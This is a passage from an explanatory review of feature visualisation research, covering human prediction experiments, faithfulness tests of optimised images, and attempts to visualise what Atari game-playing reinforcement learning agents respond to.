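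These objections concern how much follows from findings such as the V shape and the retrained versions of InceptionV1, not the findings themselves. Hilton's point would hold even if every neuron had a clear label, because a label doesn't explain how thousands of neurons together produce an answer. The circuit of the ten curve detectors took months to work out, even though the detectors were easy to name.

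Potts's objection is stronger against the claim about networks in general than against the re-examined examples, and later work has begun to test that claim on language models. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, found that most neurons in one such model had a single or clearly dominant role, though some were genuinely polysemantic. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

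Cammarata has replied that some readers took his claims too far, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question. Two examples suggest that combinations matter even when single neurons are easy to interpret. CLIP recognised photographs of San Francisco even though it has no known San Francisco neuron, and InceptionV1's curve detectors represent in-between angles only together.

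## Do the images help people predict what a neuron will do?

One of the main arguments for optimised images is that they separate what causes a neuron to fire from what merely appears alongside it, such as a bird from the branch it sits on. If so, people who have seen optimised images should predict the neuron's behaviour better than people who have seen dataset examples. Researchers published optimised images for about a decade before anyone tested this on neurons inside a network.

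### Choosing between two photographs

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) reports the first such test, which used InceptionV1. In each trial, participants saw nine images that strongly activate a channel and nine that activate it least. These reference images were either ImageNet photographs or images made with the method from *Feature Visualization*. Participants then chose which of two new photographs activates the channel strongly. The two came from opposite extremes of the channel's activation range, which made the task as easy as possible.

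The ten participants chose correctly 82% of the time with optimised images and 92% of the time with photographs. They were also more confident with photographs, and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds sooner. Without reference images, they did little better than the 50% expected from guessing.

The team had included the photographs only as a baseline and did not expect them to help more than the optimised images. Several possible explanations for this result were not supported. In a second experiment, with 23 people, participants who knew convolutional networks did no better than lay participants, and both groups did better with photographs. Photographs also helped more for channels that researchers had picked for their clear optimised images, and even when participants saw only one strongly activating image (73% correct, against about 65% for an optimised one). Participants disagreed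 about how intuitive the optimised images were, and a few found them exhausting to interpret.

One objection is that the test unfairly favours photographs because its questions also use photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want to know how a network handles natural inputs. A more serious limitation is that participants can answer correctly without identifying what causes a channel to respond. If a channel responds to birds and every reference photograph shows a bird on a branch, a participant who looks for branches will usually choose correctly. The experiment therefore shows that photographs help people recognise similar photographs, but it doesn't test whether optimised images are better at isolating the cause of a channel's response.

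### Covering part of a photograph

A second experiment, reported in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021), started from the idea that anyone who knows what causes a response should be able to predict what happens when that cause is removed. The researchers took a photograph that strongly activates an InceptionV1 channel and made two copies, each with a square of 90 by 90 pixels covered in a plain colour. In one copy, the square was where it reduced the activation most, and in the other, it was where the activation stayed highest. Participants had to choose the copy that activates the channel more. If the channel detects birds, for example, covering the bird should reduce the activation much more than covering a branch.

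The team recruited 50 people online for each of five groups. The group that saw optimised images chose correctly 67% of the time, compared with 60% for the group that saw no reference images. The other three groups scored between 66% and 67%. One saw photographs, one saw five photographs and four optimised images, and one saw photographs blurred except for the most important patch. Only the group without reference images differed significantly from the others.

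Optimised images helped people predict what a neuron would do, but no more than photographs did, and showing both together didn't help further. The improvement over having no images was small. Someone who always chose the copy in which the main object was less covered would have scored about 63% without looking at any reference images.

Careless participants are unlikely to explain the result, since the paper's two first authors took the test themselves and scored only one to six percentage points higher. The task may be too hard to reveal small differences between kinds of image. A fixed square rarely covers a feature exactly, and people did better when the two copies differed more in activation. Still, optimised images should have had an advantage on this kind of question, and they had none. Photographs also lost the ten-point lead they had in the earlier task, which would make sense if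 part of that lead came from people recognising things that merely accompany the cause of the activation.

### Newer networks and weaker activations

Both experiments used InceptionV1, the network for which researchers had mainly developed the optimisation method. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the task of choosing between two photographs for nine networks, which had 6.8 million to 89 million weights and training sets of about a million to 400 million images. For each network, the team adjusted the number of optimisation steps and the strength of the diversity term so that the images activated the units to a similar degree. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units, and about 76,000 answers passed the quality checks.

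Photographs helped people more than optimised images did for every network, giving an accuracy of around 80%. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, and neither size nor more training data made a practical difference. Optimised images helped significantly more for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 than for the ordinary version, which fits the earlier finding that such networks produce clearer images. But photographs still helped far more for that network.

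The team also ran a slightly harder version of the task for ResNet-50 and a ResNet-50 trained with CLIP's method. The reference images stayed the same, but the test photographs came from around the 99th percentile instead of the very extremes of a unit's range. Accuracy with optimised images fell almost to chance, and accuracy with photographs also dropped sharply.

Oikarinen and Weng's measurements showed that most of a unit's effect on the output comes from less extreme activations. People who have studied a unit's most extreme images may therefore be unable to predict most of that effect.

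### Replacing the participants with a program

Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of InceptionV1's roughly 7,000 units on people would take more than 200,000 answers and cost about $25,000. In 2024 Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, automated the task. Their program uses DreamSim, a measure of image similarity that its developers had trained to match human judgements. For a test photograph q, let s⁺(q) be its average similarity to the strongly activating reference images, and s⁻(q) its average similarity to the weakly activating ones. The estimated probability of a correct choice is

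p = σ(α · [(s⁺(q₁) − s⁻(q₁)) − (s⁺(q₂) − s⁻(q₂))])

where q₁ is the photograph that activates the unit more, q₂ is the other one, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) turns any number into a probability. The constant α sets how confident the program is.

Suppose q₁ has a similarity of 0.6 to the strongly activating images and 0.3 to the weakly activating ones, while q₂ has similarities of 0.4 and 0.5. The differences are 0.3 and −0.1, so the expression in square brackets is 0.4. With α = 5, the probability is σ(2), or about 88%. The average over 20 such trials is the unit's "machine interpretability score".

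The scores track human accuracy closely. Across single units, their correlation with the 2023 answers was 0.80. Random variation in those answers would limit even a perfect measure to about 0.82. For whole-network averages, the correlation was 0.98 with photographs as reference images and 0.95 with optimised images. These results depend on the similarity measure. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) tried an older measure, LPIPS, whose scores matched human judgements for a ResNet-50's early layers. On the 2024 test, LPIPS reached a correlation of only about 0.5 for single units.

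For both InceptionV1 and ResNet-50, the team also chose the 42 untested units with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest, then gave the task to 236 people. As the team had predicted before collecting these answers, people did best on the high-scoring units and worst on the low-scoring ones, with randomly chosen units in between.

The program then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks. InceptionV1 had the highest interpretability score, and more accurate classifiers tended to have lower scores (a correlation of about −0.5). The 2023 experiment, which tested only nine networks, showed no such trend for photographs.

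But the program's success also raises doubts about the task. The program only compares pictures and has no information about what causes a unit to respond. If it predicts human accuracy this well, people may also be solving the task largely by matching appearances.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found another shortcut, in which participants could rule out the test photograph that resembled the weakly activating images. They replaced the strongly activating reference photographs with ones from the middle of the unit's range, which carry almost no information about what excites it. Accuracy should have fallen to 50%, but it was 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer.

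This weakens comparisons between networks. In the 2023 experiment, ResNet-50 scored 83% and the transformer 80%, but the transformer's score is about 27 points above its new baseline, compared with 23 for ResNet-50. The comparison between optimised images and photographs is less affected, because Borowski and colleagues also ran their task without any weakly activating images, and people still did better with photographs.

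### Newer visualisation methods

The main experiments all used the 2017 optimisation method or close variants, so images made with a better method might have helped people more. Fel and colleagues tested MACO, which gives its images the frequencies of an average photograph, on a version of the task with covered squares. The units came from the output layers of VGG16, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that the team recruited 191 people and showed them the optimised images in grids of four.

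The team analysed answers from 174 participants. Participants made significantly more correct choices with MACO than with the 2017 method, with or without the mask that hides unimportant regions. Results with the 2017 method did not differ significantly from results with no images. The transformer was harder to predict than the other two networks with every method.

This is good evidence that the earlier results depended partly on the method. It doesn't show that optimised images are now as helpful as dataset examples, because no group saw photographs as references. Output units are also a favourable choice because each stands for a known class. The earlier experiments mostly examined units deep inside the networks.

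Görgün and colleagues ran a three-part study with 58 people to test VITAL, which generates images whose activations match those of real images. Participants judged how well images from different methods fitted a class label or a set of photographs that activate a neuron, and described class images in their own words. VITAL did best overall, but its images match those photographs partly because of how the method is designed. Recognising a school bus in an image is also different from predicting how the network will respond to a new photograph. Görgün and colleagues call for larger studies with more refined designs.

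Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two photographs with tasks that participants could not solve by ruling out an option. Participants saw a MACO image for a feature, nine photographs that strongly activate it, and heatmaps showing where in those photographs the feature is active. Some then clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the feature to be active. A click on a spot with average activation scored 50 and a click on the peak scored 100. Others described the feature in words, and the team measured how well the descriptions matched the photographs and each other.

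The features came from sparse autoencoders for six vision transformers. Two of the transformers had learned from labelled images, and four were "foundation models", which learn general-purpose representations from very large datasets.

| Network | Clicking score | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B (labelled images) | 86 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S (labelled images, smaller) | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
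| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

People can clearly learn something about features from these materials, even in recent networks. They were most confident about DINOv2, which had the lowest clicking score, so their confidence was a poor guide to how well they did. Features active in small, well-defined regions were easier to understand, but a network's accuracy on standard vision tasks did not predict its interpretability. These correlations are tentative because they come from only six networks. The "correct" places to click also came from an attribution method, although a second method gave broadly the same ranking. Since everyone saw photographs, heatmaps and a MACO image together, the results don't show whether the MACO image helped.

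### Descriptions written and tested by models

A network has far too many features for people to describe each one by hand. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, covers pipelines in which one model writes a description of a feature and a further step checks it. This step often tests whether the description, such as "fur", helps to predict how strongly the feature responds to pictures that weren't used to write it.

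One measure in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) calculates how clearly the pictures for a unit share a theme. In user studies that compared such measures with human judgements, the measures often outperformed the participants.

*DUNE* (2026) uses a strict version of the prediction test, based on work by Oikarinen and Weng. It chooses one concept for each unit, uses it to predict the unit's activation on held-out images, and computes the correlation between predicted and actual activations. The images cover the unit's whole range of activations, so a description that fits only the strongest ones scores badly. For the ResNet-50 neuron whose response shifts from skiing to dog-like animals, "snow" would predict the top photographs but miss the dogs.

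In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) tested which kinds of evidence are most useful for predicting the activation of sparse autoencoder features. Instead of human participants, they used GPT-5.6-Terra, a language model that can read images. The model was given evidence about a feature and had to choose which of two new photographs activates the feature more. The team built five pairs for each of 1,000 features. They chose photographs that the vision network represents as similar overall but that differ strongly in the feature's activation, which makes it harder to succeed by matching general appearance.

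One kind of evidence was new. Dataset examples can't distinguish two features that are active in the same places, such as one for the presence of a pattern on a bird's wing and one for its density. Gu and colleagues therefore changed a feature inside the network and turned the result back into a picture. For each image patch where the feature was important, they computed

h′ = h + (γ − 1)zw

where h is the network's representation of the patch, z the feature's activation there, w the feature's direction, and γ the strength of the change. Setting γ to 1 changes nothing, 0 removes the feature, and 2 doubles it. A separately trained decoder then produced an image from the altered representation, so that the visible differences could show what the feature represents.

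The table gives the model's accuracy for features of DINOv3 on two collections of bird photographs (NABirds and CUB), one of cars, and ImageNet.

| Evidence about the feature | NABirds | CUB | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written description | 62.8% | 59.0% | 61.5% | 74.1% |
| Top examples | 66.3% | 64.3% | 67.4% | 74.7% |
| Top examples and altered images | 68.2% | 65.4% | 68.4% | 71.4% |
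| Top and bottom examples | 73.0% | 70.3% | 73.2% | 76.9% |
| All three kinds of image | 74.8% | 71.4% | 74.3% | 76.2% |

Written descriptions did worst on the birds and cars, even though the same model had written them from the top examples. Putting the images into words evidently loses information the model could have used. Adding photographs that barely activate the feature improved results the most. Borowski and colleagues had also found that people did better when they saw weakly activating images as well.

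The altered images raised accuracy by one or two percentage points for birds and cars, where the categories differ in fine details. On ImageNet, they lowered accuracy for DINOv3 and raised it by only about half a point for a second network, SigLIP 2. They may be most useful when photographs fit several similar explanations, which is the problem optimised images were meant to solve.

Activation maximisation searches for a picture that raises a feature's activation, whereas Gu and colleagues raise the activation and look at how the picture changes. Like a learned prior, the decoder could add something that usually accompanies the feature but does not activate it. They did not compare the altered images with ones made by activation maximisation. A language model's accuracy also may not match people's.

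## When does a feature visualisation misrepresent a network?

An optimised image is readable if people can recognise what it shows, and faithful if it represents what the neuron does on ordinary inputs, such as photographs. An image can lack either quality, and a readable one can still be unfaithful. The experiments on human prediction tested both qualities at once, since people can only predict a neuron's response from an image that has both.

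A generated image can be faithful in some respects even when it is hard to recognise what it shows. Görgün and colleagues mapped the activations of a network's second-to-last layer for photographs of five dog breeds and for images that several methods generated for those breeds. DeepInversion's images fell among the photographs of the right breed, although it was hard to recognise a dog in them. The Fourier method's images all fell on one spot, away from any photograph.

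*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) describes how a visualisation can be easy to read but misleading. Suppose every cow in the training data stands on grass, and a unit responds only to the grass. A lifelike picture of cows on grass would wrongly suggest that the unit detects cows.

An image's final activation is a poor guide to how easy it is to interpret. When Bladon and Bent optimised images for the fusiform face area from several starting points, the image with the highest predicted response was not clearly the most face-like. They recommend choosing representative images by eye from several runs. This gives clearer illustrations, but someone who expects a face will tend to choose one, so the choice adds no evidence that the region responds to faces. Judging by eye is still common. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026), which visualises features inside an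 image generator, evaluates its pictures only qualitatively because there is no accepted measure of how well humans can interpret them.

### Comparing optimised images with photographs

Geirhos and colleagues proposed a test of faithfulness that doesn't depend on human judgement. Photographs of cats share features such as paws and whiskers, so they should activate some of the same neurons as the network processes them. A feature visualisation that explains how the network recognises cats should activate those neurons too.

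The team tested output units of InceptionV1, because each of these stands for a known class. The procedure was as follows:

1. Choose ten classes at random and make ten optimised images for each, using the method from *Feature Visualization*.
2. Run these images and a set of ImageNet photographs through the network, leaving out photographs that the network misclassifies.
3. At each layer, compare the activations for two images using Spearman's rank correlation. This is 1 if both images rank the neurons in the same order and about 0 if the two rankings are unrelated.
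4. Average the correlations for pairs of photographs from the same class, pairs from different classes, and pairs of one photograph and one optimised image for the same class.
5. Rescale the results so that photographs of the same class score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0.

Suppose that, at one layer, the average correlation is 0.5 between photographs of the same class, 0.3 between photographs of different classes, and 0.34 between photographs and optimised images. The optimised images then score (0.34 − 0.3)/(0.5 − 0.3) = 0.2.

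The optimised images scored close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network, meaning that an optimised cat image activated these layers about as differently from a cat photograph as a pizza photograph would. The similarity rose only in the last third. The mismatch would be harmless if it were limited to edges and textures in the layers near the input, but it continued into the middle layers, where neurons respond to larger patterns and parts of objects.

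The rise in the last third is only weakly reassuring, because the search directly raises the class score, so some agreement in the layers just before it is almost inevitable. Geirhos and colleagues also point out that similar activations late in the network can result from different activity in earlier layers.

Two other measures of similarity gave the same result. The team also checked whether the optimised images failed simply because they were unlike the training data. They recalculated the scores for photographs of the same and different classes using two other collections. ImageNet-V2 contains new photographs of ImageNet's classes, on which standard classifiers are 10% to 15% less accurate. NINCO contains only things outside those classes. In both collections, two photographs of the same class had much more similar activations than an optimised image and an ImageNet photograph did, except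 in the last few layers. So an ordinary change in the source or subject of the pictures is not enough to explain the mismatch.

The evidence covers only the output units of one network, for ten classes and one way of making the images. Most of the findings about InceptionV1 concern neurons in earlier layers. The comparison matches activations position by position, so a picture filled with dog faces could count as different from a portrait of one dog even if both excite the same detectors. The dog's position also varies between photographs of the same class, but those photographs probably differ less from each other than from a picture full of repeated faces.

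Although failing the test counts against an image, an image can pass and still misrepresent the unit. The lifelike cows on grass would pass, even though the unit ignores cows. Photographs that strongly activate a unit also pass, because the network processes them as it does other photographs. The test therefore cannot show which part of a picture causes the response.

### What a maximum and a minimum can reveal

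A better search might produce images that pass the test, so Geirhos and colleagues also asked whether even a perfect search could guarantee that we understand the neuron. In their mathematical setting, every input value and every activation lies between 0 and 1. The search returns the inputs with the lowest and highest activations, along with those activations, f_min and f_max. Someone then has to use these results to predict the activation for any other input.

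Predicting the midpoint of a neuron's activation range, (f_min + f_max)/2, is never off by more than half the range. Geirhos and colleagues proved that, for neural networks in general, no way of interpreting the two extremes can guarantee a smaller error.

Two functions with a single input show why:

f(x) = max(0, 2x − 1)

g(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − 2x)

| x | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
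| f(x) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| g(x) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A network can compute either f or g with a single ReLU. Both functions have a minimum of 0 at x = 0 and a maximum of 1 at x = 1. If x measures progress along a gradual blend from the least activating image to the most activating one, f is still 0 at the halfway point, while g has already reached its maximum.

Someone who has seen only the two extremes has to make the same prediction for both functions. If the prediction at x = 0.5 is p, it is wrong by p for f and by 1 − p for g, so at least one of the errors is 0.5 or more. The extremes do not even show whether the activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. (Both functions have flat stretches, so f reaches its minimum at other points too, and g its maximum. Giving those stretches a slight slope would remove the ties and hardly change the values.)

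Knowing more about the function can rule out some of the alternatives. The table shows what the extremes guarantee for different kinds of function.

| What is known about the function | Can one predict its value? | Can one tell whether it is closer to the maximum or minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is a neural network, trained or untrained | No | No |
| It consists of straight pieces | No | No |
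| It only rises, or only falls, as the inputs increase | No | No |
| It is convex (it never rises above a straight line between two of its points) | No | No |
| Its slope never exceeds a known limit | No | Only if the limit is small |
| It is a weighted sum of several inputs plus a constant | No | No |
| It is a weighted sum of one input plus a constant | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

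The functions f and g both consist of straight pieces and never fall, so neither property distinguishes them. But a slope limit of 1 rules out both, because each has a slope of 2 where it rises. Only a straight line from 0 to 1 can then connect the two extremes, so the value at 0.5 must be 0.5.

Knowing the minimum and maximum of a weighted sum of several inputs, and where they occur, is not enough to determine its value at other inputs. With two inputs between 0 and 1, for example, the functions x₁ and 1 − x₂ both have a minimum of 0 at (0, 1) and a maximum of 1 at (1, 0), but at (1, 1) x₁ gives 1 and 1 − x₂ gives 0.

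This result depends on limiting each input separately. For the neuron with weights 3 and −4, the limit was on the length of the whole input. Its maximum was 5, at (0.6, −0.8), and its minimum was −5, at the opposite input. The average of these two values is the bias, 0, and half their difference is the length of the weight vector, 5. The weights must therefore be 5 × (0.6, −0.8) = (3, −4), which, with the bias, determines the response to every input. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that a regulariser can make such functions predictable.

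The theorem describes the worst case. It shows that for nearly every function, another function has the same extremes and would make the same predictions fail, but it doesn't show how often training produces such a function. Even the proof for trained networks uses a dataset chosen to produce one, not photographs. The theorem also measures the largest error over all possible inputs, including random noise that nobody would ask about.

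People's above-chance predictions in the experiments are therefore compatible with the theorem. Their guesses may be right for the particular neurons they saw, but Geirhos and colleagues know of no way for people to tell in advance which neurons they will guess correctly. The theorem also gives no reason to replace optimised images with photographs, because two functions can share their ten highest points and still differ close to them. Testing a neuron between its extremes, as Cammarata and colleagues did with drawn curves, is a more direct remedy.

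### Are more linear units easier to understand?

If simple functions are easier to predict from their extremes, people should find units that are more linear easier to interpret. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 units of InceptionV1, for which Zimmermann and colleagues had already measured how well people could predict each unit's response from optimised images.

They started from each unit's 20 most activating photographs and ran 512 steps of optimisation on each. At every step, they measured the angle between the current gradient and the next. The neuron with weights 3 and −4 has the gradient (3, −4) everywhere, so its angle is always zero. A larger angle means the direction of steepest increase changes more as the image changes, so the unit is less linear.

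Units with smaller angles at the start of the search were easier for people to interpret (rank correlation −0.36, p = 0.001). The relationship weakened when the team included later steps. They also measured how far each search strayed from a straight line between its first and last images, but found no relationship with human accuracy (correlation 0.02).

Geirhos and colleagues call the evidence preliminary. A correlation of −0.36 accounts for about 13% of the variation in the rankings, and it appeared for only one of two reasonable measures of linearity. The test also measured how well people predicted the units' responses, not whether the images activated the network in the same way as photographs. These results justify investigating linearity further, but not yet using it to identify which images to trust.

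### Using the images to form hypotheses

Someone with access to a network can also alter it so that its visualisations mislead while its behaviour on ordinary images stays almost the same. Geirhos and colleagues therefore advise auditors not to rely on feature visualisation for a network that somebody else trained.

They still consider the method useful for exploration. They recommend using optimised images to form hypotheses rather than to confirm them, and always combining the images with other evidence, such as dataset examples. Olah and colleagues had given similar advice. With the curve detectors, for example, optimised images only suggested the hypothesis, and other tests then supported it.

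This reply answers much of the criticism of how people use the images, but it also gives the images a smaller role. If the evidence comes from the later tests, an optimised image only has to suggest a hypothesis worth testing. An unfaithful image can still waste the researcher's time or distract them from a better hypothesis.

### Keeping the activations close to those of photographs

Other researchers have tried to make the images themselves more faithful. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) starts from a photograph x₀ and exaggerates whatever excites a chosen neuron in it. The program maximises

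a(τ(x)) − λ‖h(τ(x)) − h(τ(x₀))‖

where a is the neuron's activation, h is the list of activations in another layer of the network, and τ is a random transformation that the program applies to both images. The penalty keeps the new image's activations close to those of the photograph. Penalising differences between pixels instead produced only faint patterns across the picture, while using a very deep layer for h let strange new objects appear. Early layers worked best.

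The paper repeated the layer-by-layer comparison. Conventional optimised images failed again, but the accentuated images passed. On average, their activations resembled those of photographs of the class more closely than the photographs' activations resembled one another. This shows that an optimised image can strongly activate a unit without the mismatch that Geirhos and colleagues found. However, the good score is partly due to the method's design, which starts from a photograph and penalises departures from its activations, and an unaltered photograph would also pass.

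The method can also add things that the network did not detect. Accentuating "school bus" in a photograph of an iguana changed the picture substantially, although the network had detected nothing like a bus. The paper therefore uses attribution to hide changes in regions that did not contribute to the neuron's response to the original photograph. This makes the method better suited to explaining a neuron's response to one photograph than to describing the neuron in general. In one example, it suggested that the network had misclassified a barber shop as a truck because a wrinkled curtain looked like the truck's side.

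A small experiment tested whether accentuated images help people judge photographs that activate a feature strongly but differ from its usual top examples. Participants chose which of two similar photographs activated the feature more. They were right 58.4% of the time with accentuated images, 55.9% with the top dataset examples, and 50.3% with no explanation. The paper reports a significant advantage for accentuation (p = 0.021), but its lead over dataset examples was only 2.5 percentage points, with standard errors of about five points.

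VITAL and the adjusted regularisation in Cammarata's 2026 essay have a similar aim. VITAL's relevance scores keep out irrelevant backgrounds only if the attribution method used to compute them is accurate.

Zhou and colleagues (2026) treat readability and faithfulness as competing aims, which their diffusion-based method, EnergyDPS, is designed to balance. They consider a set of images readable if its distribution is close to that of natural images, and faithful if the images activate the feature strongly enough on average.

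This definition of faithfulness is weaker than the one used in the layer-by-layer comparison, because an image could reach the required activation by activating an unusual combination of neurons in earlier layers. Görgün and colleagues also warn that diffusion models may introduce their own artefacts, which would make the images more realistic but less faithful to the network.

Zhou and colleagues also criticise dataset search. Selecting every image above a threshold can fill the sample with images that only just exceed it, so a small change in the threshold may replace many of the examples and change what the feature seems to mean. In their two-dimensional test problem, with an average score of 7, about 1.9% of the selected points lay within 0.05 of the threshold. With EnergyDPS's smooth weighting, 0.8% of the points above the same threshold were that close to it.

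### Training networks that suit the method

Geirhos and colleagues see two ways to get stronger guarantees. Researchers could abandon activation maximisation, or they could build networks about which more is known in advance, for example by using a training penalty or a different architecture to make units more linear.

Adversarial training is a step in this direction because it tends to limit how quickly a network's output can change, and a small enough limit on the slope is one of the few conditions in the theorem that help. Geirhos and colleagues found that optimised images and photographs produced more similar ranges of activation in an adversarially trained ResNet-50 than in the ordinary network. For some units, a photograph even produced a stronger activation than the optimised image. But similar ranges do not establish that the two kinds of image activate the same earlier neurons.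 The theorem also requires a known limit that is small compared with the neuron's range, which adversarial training does not by itself provide for every unit.

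## Why does the method fail on game-playing agents that see one frame at a time?

Most work on feature visualisation uses networks trained on photographs. Researchers have also tried it on networks that play video games, but the optimised images have mostly been unreadable.

These networks learn by reinforcement learning. An agent repeatedly receives an observation, such as a frame of the game, and chooses an action. The game then moves on and sometimes gives a reward, such as points. The agent's policy is the rule that assigns a probability to each action in a given situation. Nobody labels the correct action for each frame. Instead, the agent plays for millions of frames, and the training procedure adjusts the network so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. Because a reward can arrive long after the action that earned it, many agents also learn a value function, an estimate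 of the reward still to come:

V(x) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here x is the current observation, rₜ is the reward t steps later, and γ is a number slightly below one that makes later rewards count for less. If the agent is certain to receive a reward of 1 after 100 steps and no other reward, the value with γ = 0.999 is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.90. Some agents, such as the deep Q-network (DQN), instead estimate a value for each action, called a Q-value, and choose the action with the highest one.

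A program can differentiate all these outputs with respect to the pixels, so the optimisation loop works as it does for a classifier, with a Q-value or the value function in place of a class score.

### Early attempts on Atari games

*An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2018) collected agents trained with seven learning algorithms on 55 Atari games and connected them to Lucid, a feature visualisation library. The networks are small, with three convolutional layers and one fully connected layer. They take the four most recent frames as input, because a single frame does not show which way things are moving. Each frame is in grey and shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels. The program optimised all four frames together, starting from random noise. It mostly used only small random shifts as a regulariser, and sometimes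 added total variation and a penalty that sets unneeded pixels to zero.

The results were mixed. In Seaquest, where the player steers a submarine, an image for one output of Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, seemed to show the submarine's location and the seabed. Images for DQN's outputs showed nothing recognisable. In Freeway, one neuron's image resembled the lanes of the road, and in Pong some images contained vertical lines and small blobs that could be paddles and balls. Such and colleagues called these likenesses evocative and said they needed further checks.

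Real frames were more informative. By watching a video of one agent's activations during play, the team found a neuron that followed the submarine, and the patches of real frames that most activated this neuron contained the submarine. Another neuron's optimised image contained objects that blinked from frame to frame. The patches explained the blinking, since they showed that the neuron responded most when the submarine was blinking and about to run out of oxygen. For a third neuron, the optimised image was unclear, but the patches showed the submarine close to the surface.

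The networks trained by gradients sometimes had edge detectors in their first layers, though never as crisp as those of image classifiers. Such and colleagues suspected that Atari games lack the visual complexity of natural images. They suggested restricting the search with a generative model of Atari frames, as Nguyen and colleagues had done for photographs.

### Optimising inside a model of the game

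Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019) built such a model in *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They first tried the usual regularisers on a DQN agent, including total variation, Gaussian blur, and random shifts, rotations, scaling and cropping. The search still produced images that strongly activated the chosen output but looked nothing like the game. They concluded that the features these agents learn are too simple to produce a meaningful picture.

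Their generator is a variant of the variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each input into a short code and reconstructs the input from it. An encoder f turns a frame s into a bell curve over codes of 100 numbers, and a decoder turns a code drawn from that curve back into a frame ŝ. They trained it on 10,000 frames of the agent's own play, with one action in ten chosen at random, to minimise

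L(s) = Lₚ(s) + ηLₐ(s) + λ KL(f(s) ‖ N(0, I))

with η = 0.001 and λ = 0.0001. The three terms are as follows:

- Lₚ = Σ wᵢ(ŝᵢ − sᵢ)² is the difference between the two frames, with a weight wᵢ for each pixel. The weight is the pixel's share of the gradient of the agent's policy, so errors matter most where they could affect the agent's choice.
- Lₐ = ‖A(s) − A(ŝ)‖² compares the agent's outputs A for the two frames, so that the agent responds to the reconstruction as it does to the original.
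- The last term keeps the codes close to a standard bell curve. A random code then usually gives a plausible frame, which provides a starting point for the search.

The pixel weights are used because small objects can affect the outcome of a game. If the ball in Pong covers four pixels, it makes up less than 0.1% of the frame. A generator that leaves out the ball has almost no error by an ordinary measure, but the agent can't play without it. Rupprecht and colleagues tested this by letting agents play from reconstructed frames instead of real ones. The table gives the average score over 20 games.

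| Frames the agent saw | Pong | Atlantis | Q*bert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real frames | 14 | 108 | 64 |
| Reconstructed by an ordinary variational autoencoder | −8 | 95 | 26 |
| Reconstructed with weighted pixels only | 4 | 98 | 28 |
| Reconstructed by the full method | 14 | 109 | 31 |

The full method preserved what the agent needed in Pong and Atlantis, but the agent lost half its score in Q*bert. The generator must still have left out or distorted something important in that game.

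To find frames of interest, the program optimises the code and keeps it close to the bell curve. The targets use a smooth version of the highest Q-value,

M(q) = Σ qᵢe^(βqᵢ) / Σ e^(βqᵢ)

where q lists the Q-values of all the actions, and a larger β brings M closer to the true maximum. A smooth version of the lowest Q-value is m(q) = −M(−q). Minimising M gives low-value states, in which even the best action has poor prospects. Maximising m gives high-value states, in which every action has good prospects. Maximising M − m gives critical states, in which the choice of action matters a great deal. With β = 1, for example, the Q-values (2, 2, 9) have a gap of about 7, while (9, 9, 9) has none.

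The generated frames mostly made sense. Low-value frames from Seaquest showed the agent about to lose. Critical frames from Kung Fu Master showed enemies on both sides of a weakened player, where the order of attack matters. But when the program maximised the Q-value of any single action in Seaquest, many frames showed an almost empty oxygen meter, although surfacing is the only sensible action then. Rupprecht and colleagues concluded that the agent had not learned to surface for air. They then watched it play and found that it died mainly by suffocating, not by hitting enemies.

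The observed deaths are stronger evidence than the generated frames. An agent that often suffocates produces many frames with little oxygen, and the generator learned from those frames, so it could have added a low oxygen meter whatever the target was. Rupprecht and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have found the flaw in the 10,000 training frames, but argue that reviewing a handful of generated frames is much quicker.

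They also trained agents to drive fast in a simulator without hitting pedestrians. Frames that maximised one agent's preference for braking mostly showed cars and people, but some showed an empty road, which revealed that the agent braked unnecessarily. They trained a second agent in a world where pedestrians crossed only at traffic lights or when no car was coming. Its low-value frames showed cars, traffic lights and junctions, but never a car about to hit a person. The team predicted that this agent did not recognise the danger, and it hit pedestrians when tested in a world where people crossed while looking at their phones.

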